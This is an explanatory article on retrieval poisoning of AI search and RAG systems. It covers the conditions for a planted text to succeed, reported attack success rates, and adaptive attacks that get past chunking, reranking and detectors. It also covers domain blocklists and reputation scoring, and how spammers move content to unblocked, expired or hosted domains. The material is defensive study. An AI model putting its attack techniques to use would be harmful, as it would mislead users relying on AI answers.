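# Domain Reputation and Content Analysis as Defenses Against Retrieval Poisoning

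## What is retrieval poisoning, and where can a defender act?

Retrieval poisoning means planting documents where an AI system will find them, so that the system's answer serves whoever planted them. It works against systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes its answer from them. Examples include a chatbot with web search and a company assistant that searches the staff handbook. RAG keeps answers current and lets a model use material that was never in its training data, but it also gives anyone who can get a document into the collection a chance to influence the answer.

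A defender can use domain reputation or content analysis. Domain reputation judges a document by the domain it comes from, using the domain's age and history, the sites that link to it, and whether the domain is on a list of known offenders. Content analysis examines the text itself, alone or beside other texts on the same question. Email providers and search engines were using both against spammers long before anyone connected a language model to a search engine.

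### One question, from index to answer

Google's guide for website owners on AI features in Search uses the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Suppose a company wants the answer to recommend its weedkiller.

Before anyone asks a question, a crawler has to collect the company's page and store it in the index, the searchable collection of pages. A defender can refuse the page at this stage. Google's AI features use a page only if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. So a page that the spam systems keep out of search also stays out of the AI answers. Refusal is drastic because it excludes the page from the answers to every question. The defender also has to judge the page by its content and source alone, because nobody has asked a question yet.

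The model may run several searches at once to answer the question. Google calls this "query fan-out", and its examples for the lawn include searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Each search returns its own candidate pages, so the weedkiller company may need to rank well in only one search. A defender can reword the searches or restrict them to chosen sources, which changes the pages a planted page competes against.

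The retriever then ranks the stored texts. In typical research systems, an encoder *E* turns the question *q* and each stored text *d* into lists of numbers called embeddings. The retriever scores each text by how similar its embedding is to the question's, score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*d*)), and keeps the *k* texts with the highest scores. Many working systems first cut documents into short chunks, then pass the retriever's candidates to a reranker, a slower model that compares each chunk with the question more closely. A defender can demote a page at either step, for instance by including an estimate of its source's reputation in the score. Demotion can work as well as refusal because so few texts get through. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at twenty or fewer, so the weedkiller page would have no effect on this answer if it ranked thirtieth.

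The model then reads the surviving passages along with the question. At this stage, a defender can still remove a passage that conflicts with its neighbours, or have the model answer in a way that limits the weight of any one passage. The answer then appears, usually with links. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) distinguish four outcomes for a page: the answer contains its content and a link (cited), its content without a link (used), a link without its content (listed), or neither (absent). They count the first three as successes for the attacker. The "used" outcome is a problem for readers because they get the claim but can't see where it came from.

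Even after a system gives a bad answer, a defender can trace the answer to the documents behind it and remove them. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) treat this "traceback" as a separate stage of defense, though they judge existing methods better at diagnosis than prevention.

One party rarely controls all of these points. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's search engine can drop results and filter passages, but it cannot clean the index or see why a page ranked where it did. The search company can do both of those things, but it cannot check the chatbot's final answer if it never sees it.

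### What a planted document has to do

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for a successful attack, and much of the research on retrieval poisoning starts from their paper. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 review, credits them with the conditions and calls the paper authoritative.

*D* denotes the clean collection, Γ the planted texts and *Q* the question under attack. The *retrieval condition* is that the planted text must be among the *k* texts that the retriever returns for *Q* from *D* and Γ together. The *generation condition* is that the text must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues define this second condition strictly, requiring the model to give that answer when the planted text is the only text it reads. They reasoned that a text that can do this alone would probably still have some influence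 when the model reads it alongside other texts.

To test this, they took 100 factual questions from each of three standard datasets, whose collections held about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five texts. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model, and in the harder setting also knew nothing about the retriever's internals. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without the attack, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

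The failed attacks in the same experiment are more useful to a defender because they show that it is enough to stop a planted text from either being retrieved or pushing the model toward a false answer. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, planted texts that closely matched the question but carried no false answer filled the retrieved set and succeeded 3% of the time. Texts that were written to push the model toward an answer but did not resemble the question were never retrieved, and succeeded 2% of the time.

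The 97%, however, comes from a test in which around 96% of what the model read was planted, because the system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker had planted five. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve fifty texts instead, so that about a tenth were planted, success was still high, at 41%, on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need several facts.

Poisoning clearly works less well when the collection contains more text with the correct answer. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran thirteen attacks against ordinary question sets and against versions with many such texts added. On Natural Questions, the added texts cut the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 62% to 11%, but that of one variant of a later attack, CorruptRAG, only from 88% to 50%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks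 against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG for the harder task of poisoning with one planted text per question, where PoisonedRAG used five. The opposite situation on the web is a data void, a topic or search phrase on which little reliable material exists. A single page there can meet the retrieval condition almost by default.

It is also hard to measure whether a text has "swayed" an answer, because some answers mention a false claim in order to reject it. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared as a string in the output, and checked by hand that this gave similar totals. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) re-ran the attack on HotpotQA with a smaller open model, Llama 3 8B, and one planted text per question. The false answer appeared in 60 of 100 outputs, but a second language model judged that only 35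 endorsed it and could not decide on another nine. Dahal and Xiong also built planted passages that yield the false answer only in combination with a genuine passage already in the collection. Such a passage would fail the strict generation condition but could still do harm, so "it must sway the answer" is the safer wording.

### False claims, covert promotion and embedded instructions

Planted texts are meant to affect the answer in different ways. A false claim supplies wrong evidence, such as that a weedkiller is harmless to dogs when it isn't. Covert promotion pushes a product, person or cause while hiding who is behind it, as when a manufacturer writes a page of lawn reviews that appear independent. Every sentence in such a text may be true. An embedded instruction is a command written to the model, such as to disregard the user's question.

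Tran and colleagues treat the last of these separately, as prompt injection, because the planted text works as a command rather than as evidence. This distinction helps defenders because a filter can look for text that gives orders to a machine, which honest gardening pages have little reason to contain. A false claim about weedkiller is harder to filter because it has the same form as a true one. Covert promotion is even harder to catch by checking facts, since the page may contain no false ones and the deception lies in who wrote it and why. False claims and covert promotion are therefore the main concern from here on.

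### Closed collections and the open web

In a closed collection, somebody decides what goes in, so a defender can require proof of origin. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for government agencies that rejects any document without a valid digital signature from an approved source. In a small test with 500 passages, 63 attack documents and simulated signatures, the signature check alone stopped every attack from outside. Attacks by insiders with valid signing keys succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, the same as with no defense. Adding content checks reduced those rates to zero, but insiders who altered documents already in the collection still succeeded 17.5% of the time.

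Nobody can require signatures from the whole web. Guerra and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish content but has no special access to the model or the search engine. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker could host a website, post fake news, or edit Wikipedia, and they cite an earlier estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia articles could be maliciously edited. But Shen and colleagues point out that a car maker that wants an AI answer to name its sedan as America's best-selling must first get a page into the top search results, past defenses that search engines have refined for over two decades. They assume that high positions are harder to corrupt than low ones, and that planted pages stay a small minority of the results. These assumptions seem reasonable for a popular question about sedans but may be false in a data void.

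### Domain, host, page and passage

Judgments about web sources go wrong easily when it is unclear what is under judgment. Take the address blog.example.com/lawns/weeds.

| Unit | In this example | Who decides what appears there |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | example.com | The person or company that registered the name |
| Host | blog.example.com | Whoever runs that site, perhaps a customer of the registrant |
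| Page | blog.example.com/lawns/weeds | The page's writer, and anyone who can comment on it |
| Passage | One paragraph about weedkiller on that page | The same people, though the retrieval system chooses where it starts and ends |

Spammers buy domains, but a language model reads passages, so a domain and a passage on it can deserve different verdicts. If example.com is a respected newspaper, it deserves its good reputation even if the weedkiller paragraph is an advertisement posted as a reader's comment. If example.com is a blogging service, thousands of strangers publish on their own subdomains, and a single verdict on the domain treats them all alike. A domain with a terrible record may also carry a correct paragraph, copied word for word from the safety label. A defender who judges by domain would discard that paragraph, while one who judges by passage would admit it and give the reader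 a link to a site that may carry something different next week.

### Errors, and attackers who adapt

Any such judgment can produce false positives, where the defense blocks an honest source or passage, and false negatives, where it lets a planted one through. A stricter defense usually produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

The harm done by a detection error depends on where in the pipeline it happens. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest texts would remove about 88,000 of them if run over the largest collection in the PoisonedRAG experiments, while catching only a handful of planted ones. If it ran only on the five passages retrieved for each question, about one question in twenty would lose an honest passage, assuming the errors are independent. Wrongly flagging a domain removes every page on it. Some errors do no harm. Shen and colleagues note that the model may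 still answer correctly when a planted passage gets through.

Error rates measured in one situation may also be a poor guide to those in another. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that uses retrieval scores, set to flag 1% of clean cases. With one planted text per question, it caught 59 of the 60 attacks that had put the false answer into the output. With five, which could fill the whole retrieved set, it caught none. The same study found that a defense can also introduce false answers. TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them, removed the false answer from 20 of 100 outputs and added it to 20 others. The researchers read those 40 cases and found that 16 of the removals were genuine and that 6 of the additions really did endorse a false answer that the undefended system had not endorsed.

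All these figures assume an attacker who doesn't learn or guess the defense and change tactics. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested PoisonedRAG on a pipeline with chunking and reranking, two ordinary steps not added for security. Across three datasets and six language models, its success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. Chunking scattered the planted material, and the reranker ranked passages higher if they answered the question on their own. The team then redesigned the attack to account for both steps, and it succeeded 89–96% of the time. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, found a similar but weaker effect. Adding keyword matching to embedding-based retrieval cut one attack's success from 38% to zero over fifty attempts, but attackers who optimized for both methods succeeded 20–44% of the time.

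A defense that stops every attack in a test has only been shown to work against attacks designed without it in mind. A more durable measure is how much effort and money it takes to evade the defense. Rewriting a text takes little effort, and even less with a language model. Guerra and colleagues note that domains with an established record are fewer and more expensive to acquire than new ones, and that an attacker may prefer the cheap, scalable option for as long as it works.

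## How do blocklists and domain reputation scores work?

A blocklist is the simplest form of domain reputation. A program checks whether a domain is on the list before it delivers an email, opens a page or, in a RAG system, passes a document to the model. The check takes almost no time and doesn't require anyone to read the page. But a domain usually gets onto the list only after someone has noticed it causing harm, so researchers have also built systems that score domains before they appear on any list.

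### The life of a blocklist entry

Suppose someone registers a domain, puts a fake bank login page on it and emails the link to thousands of people. A defender may learn of the page through a recipient's report, a trap mailbox that exists only to collect spam, or an automated detector.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Indicator of Benignity*, describe how a large security company finds domains to block. Its detectors monitor queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates domain names into servers' numerical IP addresses. From about 7 billion queries a day, they flag some 1.6 million new domains. Software removes any on a list of exempt domains, and the rest go to the firewalls of more than 65,000 organisations, which block them.

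An attacker is free to use a domain until it appears on a blocklist. CircleID's *New Technique Detects and Eliminates Abusive Domains at Time of Registration* (2016) includes a sample of spammers' domains, some of which took several weeks or months to be listed. Lim, Sommese and colleagues also find that blocklists react too late to protect the first victims of phishing, the theft of passwords through fake sites.

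A blocklisted domain still works for anyone who doesn't use the list. To take it offline, somebody has to persuade the registrar (the company that sold the name) or the registry (the organisation that runs an ending such as .com) to suspend it. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) points out that suspension is the wrong remedy when an attacker has broken into a legitimate site. It would harm the owner and visitors, so the hosting company or the site's webmaster has to clean up the site instead.

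Blocklists make mistakes, so they need an appeals process. At the company that Liu and colleagues studied, users fill in a form naming the domain and the category it should have. Researchers reject the appeal if they have reliable evidence of harm that still holds. They accept it if they have no such evidence and can find signs of legitimate use, and they use their own judgment in the remaining cases. About 38% of appeals came without any comment, and the researchers cannot write back to ask for more information. Some users argued that a site must be harmless because it was empty or redirected them to Google, but attackers commonly use both tricks to hide a malicious page.

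If the appeal succeeds, the firewalls stop blocking the domain. Without an appeal, a domain can stay on the blocklist after the abuse has ended. Attackers commonly register a domain for only a year, so an old entry may list a domain whose registration has expired. The company accepted all 49 appeals that cited an outdated detection.

### Allowlists reverse the default

Unlike a blocklist, an allowlist keeps out unknown domains until someone approves them. An attacker therefore can't use a newly registered domain and must get malicious content onto an approved site instead. This could work for a medical assistant that answers from a few dozen chosen sites, but not for a general search tool, because nobody has vetted most legitimate sites.

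Security companies also use the word "allowlist" for something weaker, a list of domains that their detectors should normally leave alone. They fill it largely from rankings of popular sites, assuming that a heavily used site is probably respectable. Liu and colleagues tested whether longer lists would prevent more mistakes. At most about 38% of the domains in users' complaints had ever appeared in any of four public rankings. In another ranking, based on Chrome traffic, about half of those domains placed below five million. Extending the allowlist that far would also exempt many malicious domains.

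Popularity is also a poor reason to exempt a domain that hosts many users' sites. Weebly.com, a popular website-building service, accounted for 2,125 of the complaints, all about hosts under its domain. Attackers rent such hosts too, so exempting the whole domain would also exempt theirs.

### Scoring domains before anyone lists them

Attackers who go through many domains tend to put new names on old servers, draw sudden bursts of lookups to their sites, and buy names in bulk. *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2010) introduced Notos, which focuses on the reuse of servers. *EXPOSURE* (Bilge, Kirda and colleagues, 2011) focuses on lookups. *PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) focuses on bulk buying and judges domains on the day they are registered.

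| System | Main evidence | Data | Malicious domains caught | Good domains wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notos | Hosting history and neighbouring domains | 68 days of DNS records, partly from networks with 1.4 million users | 96.8% | 0.38% |
| EXPOSURE | Timing of lookups and the servers' answers | 100 billion lookups of 4.8 million domains over two and a half months | About 98% | About 1% |
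| PREDATOR | Registration records | Five months of .com and .net registrations | 70% | 0.35% |

Domain names cost much less than IP addresses, so attackers replace the names and keep the addresses. Notos, a domain reputation system, therefore looks up the addresses that a domain and its related hosts have used, along with other domains that have used the same networks. It then computes 41 features, including how many countries the addresses span, how similar the neighbouring domain names are to one another, and how many malware samples have contacted the addresses. It compares these with the features of known domains to estimate the probability *f* that the domain is malicious. The reputation score is *S* = 1 − *f*, so a score near zero means the domain is probably malicious.

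The 96.8% comes from a fairly easy test in which the "good" examples were the 500 most popular sites on the web. When Antonakakis and colleagues used the top 100,000 instead, detection fell to 80.6% and false positives rose to 0.6%. An obscure gardening blog would presumably be even harder to tell from a bad site. In a more realistic trial, they trained Notos on data through the end of July 2009 and used it to score the domains in the next day's traffic. It gave 10,294 of them a low score, and 77.6% of those appeared on public blocklists within 60 days. The team could not determine the status of the rest.

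Hosting history can also lower the scores of legitimate sites. Notos marked down goldsgym.com, for example, because its network hosted many malicious domains. If an attacker buys both new domain names and unused IP addresses, Notos has too little history to score the domains accurately.

EXPOSURE can assess a domain without a record of past abuse. It counts the domain's lookups each hour and checks for a sudden rise and fall, which is typical of a scam that lasts only days. It also uses the number of IP addresses and countries the name resolves to, the proportion of digits in the name, and how long the domain's name server allows each answer to be cached. Attackers who run sites on hijacked home computers tend to keep that period short and change it often, because the machines often go offline.

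Bilge and colleagues report two error figures for EXPOSURE. In tests on domains with known labels, it flagged about 1% of the good ones. When they ran it on 300,000 unlabelled domains, it flagged 17,686, and a check against site-rating tools suggested that 7.9% of those were harmless. The figures are compatible because the 1% is a share of good domains and the 7.9% is a share of flagged domains. The 7.9% is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular warning.

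EXPOSURE also leaves out sites that matter for retrieval poisoning. To keep the data manageable, the team ignored domains more than a year old and dropped 4.5 million of the 4.8 million domains because they had fewer than 20 lookups. An attacker who buys an aged domain would escape the analysis. An attacker whose page has almost no human visitors might also escape it, since a planted page needs only a crawler to find it.

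PREDATOR looks for malicious domains at registration, before there is any traffic to observe. According to TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016), its 22 features include bulk purchases, random-looking names and variations on a single name. It often identifies malicious domains days or weeks before blocklists do, but it misses 30% of them.

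PREDATOR has a low false-positive rate, but it would still flag many legitimate domains because most new domains are legitimate. Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016) puts new registrations at more than 80,000 a day. Dark Reading's *'Short, Brutal Lives'* reports that 2% of new .com domains landed on blocklists, and Desmet's *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD* gives a figure of 2.5% for 824,121 new .eu domains. If 2% of 80,000 domains are malicious, PREDATOR would catch 1,120 of the 1,600 and also flag about 274 legitimate ones, or roughly one in five of all the domains it flags. That is tolerable if registrars only look more closely at flagged domains before completing the sale, as Nick Feamster, one of PREDATOR's designers, intended, but refusing those domains automatically would be harsh.

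None of these detection rates carries over directly to planted web pages. The three systems look for the habits of people who run malware, phishing or spam on a large scale. A manufacturer who publishes fake lawn reviews on one sensibly named domain, with one ordinary hosting company, has few of those habits. Nosyk and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that even people who buy domains in bulk can evade prediction by spreading their purchases over several days with pauses between them.

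### When does a disposable domain pay?

An attacker doesn't need a domain to last. Let *c* be what it costs, *v* what it earns per day and *T* the number of days it operates before defenders block it. The domain pays if

*vT* > *c*.

In a hypothetical example, a domain costs an attacker $10 and earns $4 a day, so it breaks even after two and a half days. If blocklists take five days to catch it, it earns $20, and the attacker can put the $10 profit toward the next domain. If they take two days, it earns $8 and the attacker loses $2 on each domain. Raising the price above $20 would make the domain unprofitable even with five-day detection. But at a price of $2, it would break even in half a day, and two-day detection would be too slow to prevent a profit.

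Scoring domains at registration raises the attacker's cost for each domain that works. If a system blocks 70% of the attacker's domains after purchase but before they earn anything, the attacker has to buy 3.3 domains for each one that works. This raises the effective cost from $10 to about $33 and the break-even time from two and a half days to more than eight. A lucrative scheme could still be profitable. At $200 a day, it would recover $10 in 72 minutes and $33 in four hours.

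There is evidence that price affects where criminals register domains. Nosyk and colleagues studied 14,474 domains registered for phishing and compared how often criminals chose different combinations of registrar and domain ending. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and nearly half of the domains cost $2 or less. The analysis accounted for dozens of other features, but these are still correlations, and registrars that discount heavily may also be lax in ways the team didn't measure.

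The time it took to suspend a domain had little effect. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that a phishing page can collect enough passwords to be worthwhile even if it is up only briefly. The formula assumes steady earnings, but a phishing site may make most of its money in the first few hours. A page planted to recommend a weedkiller probably earns more gradually, as people ask about weeds, so faster detection may reduce its earnings more. The study covered only phishing, so it didn't test this.

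Raising the price of one domain ending may also just push attackers to others. When the registry for China's .cn raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements for buyers, spammers switched to other endings. For an attacker who doesn't care about the ending, *c* is the price of the cheapest domain that works.

### Why honest newcomers pay

Disposable domains are useful to attackers because each replacement starts without a bad record. A defender could treat every new domain with suspicion, but that seems unfair to the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that some unfairness of this kind is very hard to avoid wherever people can replace their identities for free.

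In their model, people meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheater gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. In each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past behaviour attached to a name.

Players with permanent names can easily sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But when new names are free, a cheat can take the payoff of 2, drop the name and come back as a newcomer, so trusting newcomers rewards cheating. Threatening to stop cooperating altogether whenever anyone cheats would fail in a large group, because somebody will cheat or make a mistake in almost every round, and cooperation would collapse.

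Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Newcomers cooperate while established players are allowed to cheat them some of the time. An established player who cheats out of turn would have to start again as a newcomer, so a good record becomes worth keeping. This lowers the average gain per round from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the average gain is roughly 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large group with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. An established player must always have more to lose than a newcomer, and the least wasteful way to ensure this is to transfer some of the newcomers' gains to the established players.

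A new website's dues might be a low search ranking or a few months in spam folders, while older competitors get the visitors. Dark Reading describes a blunt version of this, a proposal by the internet engineer Paul Vixie to hold all new domains, "good or bad", in a "penalty box" for hours, days or a week. The model may understate the hardship on the web, because its newcomers collect dues from others if they stay long enough, and a small business that fails in its first year for lack of visitors never reaches that stage.

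Friedman and Resnick considered charging newcomers an entry fee instead, which would let people trust them straight away. But because people differ in wealth, a fee that keeps out some honest people may still be too low to deter a rich cheat. Domain prices have the same problem. Nosyk and colleagues found phishing domains that cost as much as $69, and suggest that price matters less to criminals with a supply of stolen credit cards.

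Friedman and Resnick preferred identities that people cannot replace. A trusted intermediary would issue each person one pseudonym per community, using cryptography so that even the intermediary would not know which pseudonym belonged to whom. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, takes up a related idea for online communities. By contrast, one person can buy hundreds of domains, but some registries restrict who may register or, like Denmark's .dk, check buyers' identities. Nosyk and colleagues found 63% less abuse where strict restrictions applied, but they warn that if every registry did this, attackers might turn to stolen identities or hacked websites.

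### How often do defenders block honest sites?

Liu and colleagues offer the largest record of such mistakes. From 2019 to 2024, the security company's users sent it 123,491 complaints about domains they believed it had wrongly blocked. The company accepted 121,073 of them, or 98%.

This doesn't mean that 98% of the company's blocks were wrong, because each year its detectors flag more than 500 million domains (1.6 million a day) and it receives about 20,000 complaints. The ratio of complaints to detections, a few thousandths of a percent, isn't an error rate either, because a mistake is recorded only if someone at a client organisation tries to reach the site, notices the block and reports it. Some staff probably just unblock the site on their own firewall.

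Complaints reveal only some of the domains flagged by mistake. The researchers' tool, IOBHunter, uses a language model to search the web for evidence that a flagged domain is legitimate, and accepts the evidence only if it can trace a chain of trusted sources back to a government organisation. The researchers ran it on 15 million domains flagged over two months in 2025, and the company confirmed 4,338 as mistakes, compared with an average of about 3,400 complaints per two months in the earlier period. The true number of mistakes is probably higher still, because many legitimate sites have no such chain.

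On the other hand, some accepted complaints concern domains that deserved blocking at the time. Many belonged to small businesses with hacked websites, which the owners had cleaned up before anyone complained. The detector was right, but the blocklist was slow to remove the domains, and that delay may have lost the businesses customers just as a false detection would.

The delay in complaints is the most useful finding for anyone testing a detector. Only about 10% of complaints came within a week of detection and 23% within 30 days, and it took 120 days for half of them to arrive. EXPOSURE produced no known false positives in a two-week trial at an internet provider, but at this pace most complaints would have arrived after the trial ended.

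The mistakes were also scattered. Almost 98% of the hosts in the complaints appeared only once, and most had a domain to themselves, so the company could not fix the problem by correcting a few big errors. If an AI search tool used the same blocklist, its operators would probably hear about even fewer mistakes, because someone reading an AI answer can't tell that the system dropped a good source, while someone blocked by a firewall knows which site is missing and can ask for it back.

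## How did spammers move content to domains that were not yet blocked?

A blocklist entry applies to a domain name, and whoever controls the page there can copy it to another domain in seconds. If the domain where the weedkiller company publishes its fake lawn reviews is blocked, the company still has the text, the page design and the product, and needs only a domain without a bad record. Content laundering means republishing distrusted material through sites that don't carry its source's reputation. The Pravda network of pro-Russian news sites launders political material, but the detailed measurements come mostly from studies of people who wanted search traffic for counterfeit handbags, gambling or fake antivirus software.

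Spammers could use four main methods: registering new domains in bulk, buying old ones, redirecting visitors through hacked or throwaway sites, and publishing on someone else's reputable site (parasite hosting).

### Registering new domains in bulk

A new domain is cheap and starts without a bad record. Hao, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Domain Registration Behavior of Spammers*, studied how spammers bought such domains. They identified 12.8 million new domains from all changes to the .com directory, recorded every five minutes from March to July 2012. They counted a domain as a spammer's if it later appeared in a trap mailbox or on one of two large blocklists. About 1% of the new domains (134,455) met this test. About 70% of these appeared in only one of the three sources, so many others probably escaped all three.

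Spammers used most domains very briefly. More than 60% of the .com domains in the trap mailbox appeared there on only one day each. A blocklist that took two days to add such a domain would have listed it after spammers had stopped using it, although they may have dropped domains so quickly partly because blocklists were effective.

An operation that goes through domains this fast has to keep buying them. Half of the spammer domains came in groups of ten or more from the same registrar within the same five minutes, and over a tenth came in batches of more than 200. But a busy registrar sells many domains in any five minutes, so Hao and colleagues needed to know what a normal number was for each one. They assumed that customers arrive independently and that each buys a varying number of domains. The total sold in five minutes is then

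*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of customers and *X*ᵢ is the number of domains that customer *i* buys. Both numbers follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for counts of independent events. The team fitted this model to each registrar for each hour of the day, leaving out the busiest periods where that improved the fit. They called a five-minute period a spike if the model gave a chance of one in 10,000 or less of so many sales.

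Spikes contained 42% of the spammer domains but only 15% of all new domains. Even so, being in a spike isn't a good enough reason to block a domain, because by these figures only about 3% of the domains in spikes belonged to known spammers. A registrar that refused every domain in a spike would turn away more than 30 other domains for each spammer domain it stopped.

Spammers also favoured certain registrars. Ten companies sold about 70% of the spammer domains but only about 20% of all new ones. Two of the ten, eNom and Moniker, alone sold 46% of the spammer domains. Moniker let customers register up to 500 domains at a time, and roughly 30% of its new .com domains went to known spammers. At eNom, a much larger company, the share was under 4%. Distrusting every new domain from Moniker might have been reasonable, but the same rule for eNom would have affected about 26 other domains for every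 spammer domain.

The names did little to distinguish spammers' domains from others. Among brand-new domains in spikes, 84% of the spammers' names contained an English word, compared with 82% of the rest. Spammers can also change where they buy domains. Prince (2010) reports in *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* that they increasingly moved to Russian domains after China tightened its registration rules.

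### Getting thousands of hosts from one purchase

The owner of a domain can create a wildcard DNS record, which makes every possible subdomain lead to the owner's server. Businesses use wildcards for convenience, but search spammers in China used them to build "spider pools", networks of junk sites that keep a search engine's crawler (or spider) following links from one invented subdomain to the next. Software assembled the pages from popular novels and lists of search phrases, and changed most of the links at each visit. Eventually, the crawler reached a paying customer's site. Crawlers might otherwise take a long time to visit a new site with no reputation.

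For *The Ever-Changing Labyrinth* (2016), Du, Yang and colleagues paid one of these pools about $8 to promote test sites. During the campaign, Google's daily visits rose from 28 to 66, and those of Baidu, China's largest search engine, rose from 4.5 to 37.5. The team traced the pool to 514 domains with 44,054 hosts, or about 86 hosts per domain. A blocklist could not have kept up with the pool host by host, but it could have covered the pool with 514 domain entries.

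To find other pools, the researchers checked 13.5 million domains under 22 endings. Wherever they found a wildcard, they fetched the site's list of links twice and flagged the domain if more than a fifth of the links had changed. They flagged 458,000 domains, and manual checks of samples suggested that fewer than 1% were mistakes.

Some registrars sold domain names for as little as $0.99, so the owners could treat them as disposable. The first pool shrank from about 1,800 domains to 600 when many registrations expired, but new purchases brought it back to 1,600 by the end of a 25-day observation.

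Du and colleagues looked up 15,816 domains from 21 pools on VirusTotal, a service that combines many blocklists, and found only 474 (3%) on any of them. This is probably because most of the pages had no malware or phishing forms. A page planted to influence an AI answer doesn't need either, so it could escape the same blocklists.

The pools targeted long, unusual search phrases for which few established sites compete. Such phrases closely resemble data voids. The team searched for 43 phrases of the kind the pools promoted and found pool pages on the first page of results for 27 of them on Google and 30 on Baidu.

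### Buying a domain with a past

A defender can check a domain's age and distrust new ones, but spammers can avoid this by buying an expired domain. When the owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can register it, and other sites' links to the old pages still point there. Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues (2018) report in *Panning for gold.com* that hundreds of thousands of domains expire every day. Most are worthless, but some are valuable for this leftover trust. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues note in *Web Spam Detection* that buying such domains gives link farms, groups of sites built to raise one another's rankings, links from honest sites.

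About 32% of the spammer domains in the .com study had been registered before. Most of these had been unused for less than 90 days. Only 6.8% had appeared on a blocklist or in the trap mailbox during the five months before the study, and Hao and colleagues conclude that spammers deliberately choose names with clean histories. They may be right, but most expired domains presumably have clean histories, so a spammer who picked them at random would also get mostly clean ones.

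Ordinary spammers usually bought expired domains that no one had claimed immediately. Services that register a sought-after name the moment it expires charged $59 to $69, compared with $8 to $12 for a normal registration, and only 2% of spammer domains changed hands that quickly. Private blog networks can afford better names because they make money from each one repeatedly. The operator buys domains that already have good links, sets up an ordinary-looking blog on each and sells links from the posts.

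To study these networks for *Purchased Fame* (2019), Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues revived 12 expired sites from archived copies, left them alone for at least four months, and then bought links to each for $6 to $86. Most of the $6 services put links in fake user profiles on other people's sites. For $24 to $30, the team got five links from posts on the seller's own blogs.

The researchers started with 50 blogs identified through the purchases. They followed the links on these blogs to find other likely customers, then looked up which other sites linked to those customers. This produced 1,027 sites, and they identified 252 more network sites among them by hand. They repeated the process from those 252 and got 52,777 sites, which were too many to read.

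They therefore trained a classifier on the labelled examples. Using only the content and structure of each site's pages, it identified 74% of the network sites. Adding data on which customers a site linked to, and who else linked to those customers, raised this to 98%. The classifier flagged 3,552 of the 52,777 sites. These results come from sites that already had links in common with suspected customers. Network sites are much rarer on the web as a whole, and the researchers warn that even a very good classifier would raise many false alarms there.

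Some of the networks were large. Grouping sites that shared at least 12 customers produced clusters of up to 540 sites. One seller, Marketing1on1, appeared to run 1,544 domains and sold packages starting at $49. Van Goethem and colleagues estimated that it took in at least $172,000 a month and spent about $31,000 on domains and hosting. Unlike a spammer using $0.99 domains, such an operator has a lot to lose if a search engine discovers the network.

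None of the expensive services clearly improved a site's ranking in Google, and two of the sites dropped. But in Bing, four of the 12 sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place, including one of the two that had dropped in Google. Twelve purchases are too few to show how often bought links work, but they show that the same purchase can raise a site's ranking in one search engine and lower it in another.

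Some customers used their new reputation only after a delay. Over 35 days, the team saw 25,271 domains receive links from the networks. Of these, 1,081 served malicious content, on average 138 days later. Anyone who inspected those sites when the links appeared would have found nothing wrong. The networks' own domains can be easier to check, because historical registration records show when a name lapsed and when someone re-registered it. A defender who looks only at a name's age will miss the change of owner.

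TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, close to a fifth of all new registrations. One group, which Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel, uses expired domains to send visitors from streaming sites to gambling platforms. It controls more than 10,000 domains and has spent an estimated $7 million on expired names, or about $700 each if it bought 10,000 this way. According to Security Affairs' *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware*, 24% of the domains the group buys go live on the day of purchase and 76% within a week, before security systems have updated their assessments.

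### Redirecting visitors through hacked sites

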